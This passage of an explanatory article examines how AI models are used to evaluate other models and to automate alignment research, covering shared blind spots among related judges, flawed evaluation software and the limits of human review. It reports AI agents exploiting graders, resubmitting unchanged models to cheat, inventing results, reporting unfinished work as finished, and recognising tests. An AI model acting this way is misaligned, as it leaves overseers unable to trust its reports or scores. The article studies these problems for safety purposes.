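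Neither reason covers honest mistakes. A model with no harmful goals can still misread a result or break a test while repairing it. Opus 4.6 was also one of the two models that Ryan Greenblatt found reporting unfinished work as finished. Anthropic did recognise that people might miss such errors, and warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

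The section does not give the number of changes the model made or the share that a person reviewed, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many errors remained. Using the model may even have reduced errors, because evaluation software has bugs whoever writes it, and rushed staff without AI might have left more of them in place. Judging the model's effect would require a comparison with what the same people would have achieved in the same time without it, and there are no figures for that.

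### How much depended on the scores

A small error in a score matters most when the score is close to a limit that triggers stricter safeguards. One of Anthropic's limits is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with the tools available then or soon after.

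Those employees' answers were a partly independent check, because a bug in the evaluation software would not have changed what they had seen for themselves. But they were judging their own employer's model, and some thought that sufficiently powerful tools would already make the difference. One test supported this view, because the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

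Other precautions would have limited the damage from a bug. The company tested several versions of the model during training and used the highest score. This protects against a fault that spoils one run, but not one that lowers every version's score. A separate internal team criticised the evaluators' report before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. That team could question the reasoning, but would have had to examine the software to find a mistake like the one with the crashes.

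For biological weapons, part of the evidence came from a trial in which experts wrote laboratory plans with the model's help. These experts made slightly more critical errors than experts who used its predecessor. Software is less likely to distort such a result if people judge the plans themselves. Anthropic still described its conclusion about these weapons as less clear than it would like.

### Relatives as judges

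Other Claude models did much of the evaluation of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training records so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. A version of Opus 4.7 without safety training and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, took part in about 2,600 automated sessions that probed and scored Opus 4.8's behaviour.

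In an online post in June 2026, a critic of the Opus 4.8 card objected that these models come from the same family and tend to reason in similar ways, so their agreement may show only that the family is consistent. The critic did not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe and called the card more transparent than most, but argued that its conclusions were more confident than its methods allowed.

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's judgements might carry over its biases. It tested whether the model gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and took the result as a sign that bias was not driving the scores. The critic pointed out that this test can reveal favouritism but not a shared mistake. If the judge and the model it is judging overlook the same kind of flaw, the judge will pass it whatever the label.

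A check is weaker when the checker shares the system's blind spots. Suppose a system has an even chance of being sound, and any checker passes a sound system 95% of the time. Suppose also that an independent checker passes a flawed system 20% of the time, while a checker closely related to the system passes a flawed one 60% of the time because it overlooks many of the same flaws the system does.

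| | Independent checker | Close relative |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a sound system | 95% | 95% |
| Passes a flawed system | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that a system is sound if it passes | 83% | 61% |

The related model's approval raises the chance that the system is sound from 50% to only 61%. If the checker passed flawed systems as readily as sound ones, its approval would leave the chance at 50%. A model that checks its own work comes closest to this extreme, since it may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. These percentages are invented. Nobody appears to have measured how many blind spots Opus 4.7 shares with Opus 4.8, so the shared ones could weaken the check a little or a lot.

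The possibility of undetected errors weakens an AI reviewer's approvals much more than its objections. Anthropic let Mythos Preview read internal discussions about Opus 4.8 and a nearly final draft of that model's card. Mythos Preview judged the draft mostly accurate but suggested three improvements. One was to acknowledge that none of the tests checked whether the model was gaming its training. People can judge that point without trusting Mythos Preview. Its view that the rest was accurate deserves less weight, because a reader can't tell whether it examined everything or missed the same things as related models.

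A different method of checking can reveal more problems than another reviewer of the same kind. In about 0.1% of its training tasks, Opus 4.8 wrote in its reasoning about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in about 0.5% of sampled tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second depends on how researchers phrased the question and includes some harmless cases. But a person or an AI judge reading only the written reasoning would miss anything the model does not write down.

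### Outside testers and spot checks

Testers outside the company can avoid some of these shared mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute, the American government body CAISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which sets AI agents long practical tasks, tested Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. If outsiders write their own evaluation software, a bug in Anthropic's cannot affect their results. They also have less reason than Anthropic to hope for a good score.

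Outside testers may still use methods similar to the company's. For Opus 4.8, the British institute and Andon Labs used an automated tool called Petri to run tests like Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios. The institute also ran tests of its own design. When asked, Opus 4.8 could tell the institute's tests from real use with 79% accuracy. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may mislead outside testers as well as the company. Apollo Research raised this problem about Opus 4.6, because the model's awareness of being tested made it harder to establish whether its goals were safe.

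Outsiders can also review the argument itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers could do this only because DeepMind had published its argument, and they want other developers to publish theirs. The closest earlier work they know of is by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models.

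Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 shortly after it released the model. Members of the public who found a mistake in the report could therefore influence later decisions, but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

People inside a company can recheck a random sample of the AI's work. Suppose a model made hundreds of changes to the evaluation software, and a programmer examines 60 of them at random and finds no faults. If the programmer would have noticed any fault, the share of faulty changes is very probably below 5%. But in the experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code, people fixed only 39% of the defects. If the programmer notices faults at that rate, the limit rises to about 12%. It would make sense to examine every change that can affect a score and sample only the rest.

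The sample that people check has to include sessions that the AI judge passed. If they read only the sessions it flagged as worrying, they will learn about its false alarms but not about what it missed. They would learn more about its detection rate by reading 100 of the sessions it passed, especially if they wrote down their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

Evaluators could also run a repaired test on an older model whose score they already know. If that score changes, the repair did more than stop a crash. This check doesn't require people to trust the model that made the repair or to understand every line of the code. It would miss a fault that affects only more capable models, such as a time limit that cuts off long attempts the older model would never make.

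## The case that automated alignment research would hide its errors

When Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the software that was testing it, Anthropic's staff still chose the tests and decided what the scores meant. AI developers expect to delegate much more of this work. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to work out how to align far more capable systems. The team aimed to finish within four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It has since broken up, but Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems start improving themselves.

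The argument for delegating alignment research to AI is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith worries that fast AI labour will make systems more capable while safety work still depends on slow, scarce people.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that even honest AIs could make errors in alignment research that nobody notices, and that these errors could lead a developer to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026).

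### How the plan would work

Bowkis and colleagues describe a series of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of the current agent work alongside people to find ways of aligning its successor and to gather evidence about whether the successor is *scheming*, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. They combine this evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be safe. A safety case is one form of this assessment. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess the next one.

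At first, agents would run experiments and build tests, while people chose the research directions and weighed the evidence. Later, agents would invent new ways to measure alignment and write the assessments themselves. People would then read the results, as a funding body does with research it has paid for.

The first agent has to be trustworthy, and each new agent has to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the old one can help align it. A scheming first agent could sabotage the research. If the research produced no solution, people would at least know that. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if everyone works honestly and the assessment is persuasive but wrong.

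### Research that people judge badly

A mathematical proof or a working program has clear criteria of success, and experts usually agree on whether it meets them. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, have no clear criteria, but people still judge them well. A *hard-to-supervise task* has no clear criteria of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

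Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise tasks. One is judging how much researchers can infer about a very powerful AI from indirect evidence. A developer can't put such an AI in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or smaller models deliberately made to misbehave. Another such task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

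The history of science is cited as evidence that people judge research badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but also that a good experiment can expose it.

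In both 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The two experts who rated AI-written objections to safety cases also agreed little more often than chance on some questions.

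Disagreement among reviewers does not alone make a task hard to supervise in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. Averaging many reviewers' opinions removes most of their random mistakes but leaves any bias they share. The evidence shows that experts often disagree about research, but not how often they are all wrong in the same direction about alignment.

### Errors in a single result

An agent might find that a training method makes a small model more honest on a standard test, and conclude that it will make a much larger model honest. That conclusion could be false even if the experiment is sound. If people are bad at judging this kind of conclusion, training agents for human approval could teach the agents to make such mistakes.

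There is good evidence that AI agents make errors in research, including convincing false proofs and false reports of success. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily, but predict that catching them will become harder as agents take on work that is more difficult to verify.

They also expect errors to spread when agents start to design the measures that other agents optimise. A flaw in a widely used measure affects every result that depends on it, not just the result of one experiment.

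### Errors in combining results

An assessment can also be wrong even when each study behind it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the theory that an AI assistant is in effect a character the model has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

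Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. They run ten studies, each of which gives the result "safe" 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for an unsafe one. A "safe" result is then twice as likely from a safe model, so each one halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If all ten results are "safe" and the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1 in 4 against safety to

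(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096

which is a risk of about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. In that case, each study gives the result "safe" 80% of the time whether the model is safe or not. The chance of ten "safe" results is

- for a safe model: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- for an unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

If the studies were independent, ten "safe" results would be 1,024 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Here they are only about ten times as likely, so the risk that the model is unsafe is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than it would be with independent studies.

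| Number of studies, all with the result "safe" | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Further studies of the same kind cannot bring the risk below about 2.4%, however many agents run them. But after the first ten studies, one of equal quality that did not depend on the assumption would halve the risk to about 1.2%. An organisation with thousands of AI researchers would therefore gain more from using a different method than from running more studies of the same kind.

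The arithmetic is certain, but nobody knows the chance that a shared assumption is false, and some of these assumptions are hard to identify. The links between studies can also change suddenly. For example, researchers might reasonably assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If a new model learned to, every study that relied on that assumption would fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues considered having an agent pick out a few key papers, so that people would have fewer links to track. But the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, and that judgement is also hard to check.

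### Why an AI's errors might be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-run research would be harder to find:

| Reason | How it could hide errors | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | Training removes the errors that graders notice and leaves those they miss | Some experimental evidence, partly disputed |
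| Unfamiliar mistakes | Reviewers look for the kinds of mistake that people make | Mostly hypothetical examples |
| Shared origins | Copies of a model have the same weights, training and data, so they may make the same mistakes | Some evidence that agents choose similar methods |
| Volume of research | Reviewers have less time for each result and more links between results to track | Agents already produce more than people can check, but its effect on alignment reviewers is unmeasured |
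| Arguments people can't follow | Nobody can find a mistake in reasoning they don't understand | A prediction about future systems |

An agent might make a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer could easily spot that file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues that a reviewer would not think to check.

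The evidence for shared origins comes from an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct common faults in language models. For *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power-seeking. However, the agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results, which might make human researchers converge too.

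The five reasons differ greatly in strength. Approval training is the best supported and also applies to today's systems. The prediction about arguments that people can't follow would be the most serious if it came true, because extra time and care would not help the reviewer.

### No safe trial and error

Most fields can tolerate undetected errors because later experiments or practical failures expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this for very capable systems, because the failure that exposes the error might be the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent.

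*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, compares alignment research with research on making AI more useful. A developer who wants an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and learn from the losses. In medicine, researchers can test a drug on cells in a dish, which is safe but may reveal little about patients, or on patients, which reveals more but could kill them. For a superintelligent AI, the equivalent of the patient trial is to release it and see whether it causes a disaster.

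This premise is a prediction about future systems and is too strong as a description of current ones. Developers do learn from the faults of the models they have tested and released. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents in Anthropic's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People disagree mainly about how well such lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. A reader of the institute's note pointed out that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as developers release them more often. Smaller gaps would make evidence about one model more relevant to the next. But a developer would still need to know beforehand which step would leave it unable to recover from a mistake.

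### Research that a benchmark can grade

Anthropic's automated researchers, which Chen and colleagues described in August 2026, are evidence that some alignment research needs much less case-by-case human judgement. The study covered ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent could then try another method.

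Chen and colleagues made the score hard to cheat. It was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret from them. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

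For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in open-ended conversations run by Petri, the automated auditing tool.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

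The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would be only about 1 above. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, and that people can then refine those methods.

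People still had to choose the benchmarks, and their choice affected the result, since the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. A benchmark also cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, or one that appears only after an agent has worked for days. The study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

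Chen and colleagues titled an earlier version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote in it that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. In the later version, they removed that phrase, dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also warned that the results may not apply to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

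It is also unknown how much cheating in the study went undetected. Automated monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, decided which suspected cases were real. There is no figure for the share of cheating that this monitoring caught.

Another experiment was closer to the disputed plan because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65% in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was a less independent test here than in the main experiments, where nobody had used it to select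 the methods.

### Research that experts had to grade

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research that benchmarks can't grade. They gave the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments for each. The agent could not look up the answers because they were not yet online. The papers' authors then graded its work as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS.

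One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike the kind it can handle. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' first ideas. Even so, the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

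The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. Both agents gave up on promising ideas too soon, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. After a few unsuccessful attempts to build a detector, one agent argued that the model's internal signals were of no use for detection. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A similar leap in a safety assessment would be dangerous, for instance if an agent looked for a few signs of scheming, found none and concluded that there was no scheming.

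An AI reviewer that the agents consulted noticed many of the same weaknesses and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. Both also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish how accurate the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

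This is good evidence that agents struggle with judgement in research, though it comes from only two papers. The experts found the errors, so the study isn't evidence that such errors go unnoticed. But the experts had spent months on the same questions, and a developer that hands new research to AI will often have nobody who has already worked out the answer. The study also found five cases of a helper agent inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five, but there may have been others that both it and the researchers missed.

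The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, and saw most of the same faults. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

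The study and the warning from Bowkis and colleagues are not fully independent either. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the Kirgis team, co-authors at the AI Security Institute suggested the idea behind the method. Two of the institute's researchers helped run the experiment and review one of the papers. Bowkis and colleagues thank the same two for discussing their own paper.

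### Leike's case for delegation

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in January 2026 that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, this model could too. He thinks they could check such a model because its work would be in their own field and they could understand it by reading it.

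He also thinks such a model is close. By then, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the test transcripts. Models from several companies had also become better behaved in automated audits over the previous year. He considers these audits the best available measure, though a very imperfect one.

Leike concedes that his team made little progress on tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this rules out the plan, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. Deciding which ideas are worth pursuing takes only a small part of researchers' time. If agents are bad at deciding, they could try many ideas instead, and people could then have the agents replicate the most interesting results many times.

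Replication would catch coding mistakes and lucky results, but it would not help much against a shared false assumption. In the example with ten studies, repeating the work by the same method, however many times, still leaves a risk of about 2.4%. A small share of researchers' time may also account for a large share of the risk, if that is when they decide what the evidence means.

A reader who replied to Leike's post doubted that anyone could separate the judgement from the routine work. An agent that writes research code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't realistically check every such decision. The reader added that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, which would be less true if one model did most of the research.

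*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not good enough for AI to take over from here. It points out that dishonesty and the exploitation of flawed goals are still unsolved, and that AI systems are far less reliable than high-stakes uses require.

Whether delegation is wise also depends on the alternative. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options." If people working alone would fall behind anyway, AI research with some hidden errors could still be the safer choice. Slowing the development of more capable systems would give people more time to check, but Transformer found little sign that governments or companies would agree to it. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to solve the problem of hidden errors before automating alignment research, because an overconfident assessment could be worse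 than admitting that nobody knows.

### Honest failure

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, thought in a LessWrong discussion that an AI's innocent mistakes might be more dangerous than a lack of effort. People can see a lack of effort because it also affects ordinary tasks. Dai worried that developers might fix it and produce AIs that seem well aligned but still can't reliably solve hard alignment problems. Their solutions would look good to people and to the AIs themselves.

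Greenblatt's agents often admitted to skipping steps when he asked. An honest AI that believes its own wrong answer would be harder to catch, because it would sincerely reply that the work is sound. Making AIs more honest would remove many false reports, but also some of the visible failures that remind people to check.

The agents in the Kirgis study were already closer to this second kind. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the researchers found no significant attempt to cheat, but the agents still produced poor research.

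One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper expected that people who know AI-written research contains errors, but can't tell where, would give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

This is a strong reply, because a developer that allows for a shared flaw is much less overconfident than one that treats all the evidence as independent. But the allowance has to be roughly the right size. In the earlier example, a developer that assumes a 10% chance of a false shared assumption will estimate the risk at 2.5%, but if the true chance is 30%, the risk is about 7%. Experiments give little reason to expect people to get the allowance right. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they read, while the ChatBench workers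 gave good answers too little weight.

### Training on tasks that people can check

If people can't reliably grade the hardest research tasks, a developer could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns what makes models honest and can design a better test.

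An agent could become very good at predicting the results of existing tests without learning anything about the aspects of honesty those tests don't measure. To find out whether its skill carried over to a new test, someone would have to judge that test, which people do badly.

Some say that language models already do well at writing, which also lacks clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing and can therefore train models on it directly. In the Anthropic study, improvements on several benchmarks carried over to a secret one. This offers limited encouragement, because the researchers could score the secret benchmark too. The result shows that skills can transfer between measurable tasks, but not that they transfer to tasks nobody can measure.

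A developer could trust this kind of training more if researchers understood why skills carry over in some cases and not others. Researchers might then predict, without grading the final task, when the training would work.

### Breaking a judgement into smaller parts

Another remedy is *scalable oversight*, a group of methods for helping people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In a *debate*, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers and narrow their dispute to one decisive point, which a person then judges.

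Some of the smaller questions would still need judgement. To assess whether a new agent is safe, someone might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to that agent. The method is still useful if people judge such questions better than the original question, but researchers don't yet know how often they do in alignment research.

Combining the answers may be harder. Existing methods work best when the parts form a logical argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step holds, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example with ten studies, people could judge every study correctly and still put the risk at 0.02%, because none of the smaller questions covered the assumption the studies shared.

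Engineers who write safety cases have proposed *Bayesian belief networks* as a partial solution. These diagrams show how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. If someone adds the shared assumption to the diagram with a 10% chance of being false, the calculation gives the correct 2.5%. The diagram can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, but a reviewer can at least see which assumptions it leaves out.

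### Tests of whether people would notice

Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research on its own. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that would help fill this gap.

Researchers could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff, so that the answers are already known. The Kirgis study used a similar method. They could also choose tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, and measure whether an oversight method brings the non-experts closer to the experts. This would directly test whether decomposition works. But the experts' answers have to be right, so the experiment cannot include questions on which the whole field is mistaken.

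Researchers could test how well agents combine evidence by asking them to predict sets of events that depend on one another. This is one of the easier proposals to carry out, because researchers can eventually check the predictions against what happened.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone, and a better prediction would earn a higher score. This would save reviewers a lot of reading. However, the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if those rest on a false assumption, the condensed version will probably preserve it.

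Of the proposals, a contest with planted errors would most directly measure a detection rate. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers can then compare review methods. The measured rate could still be too high, because an agent can plant only errors that it recognises as errors. Dai and Bowkis and colleagues most fear mistakes that the agent believes are correct.
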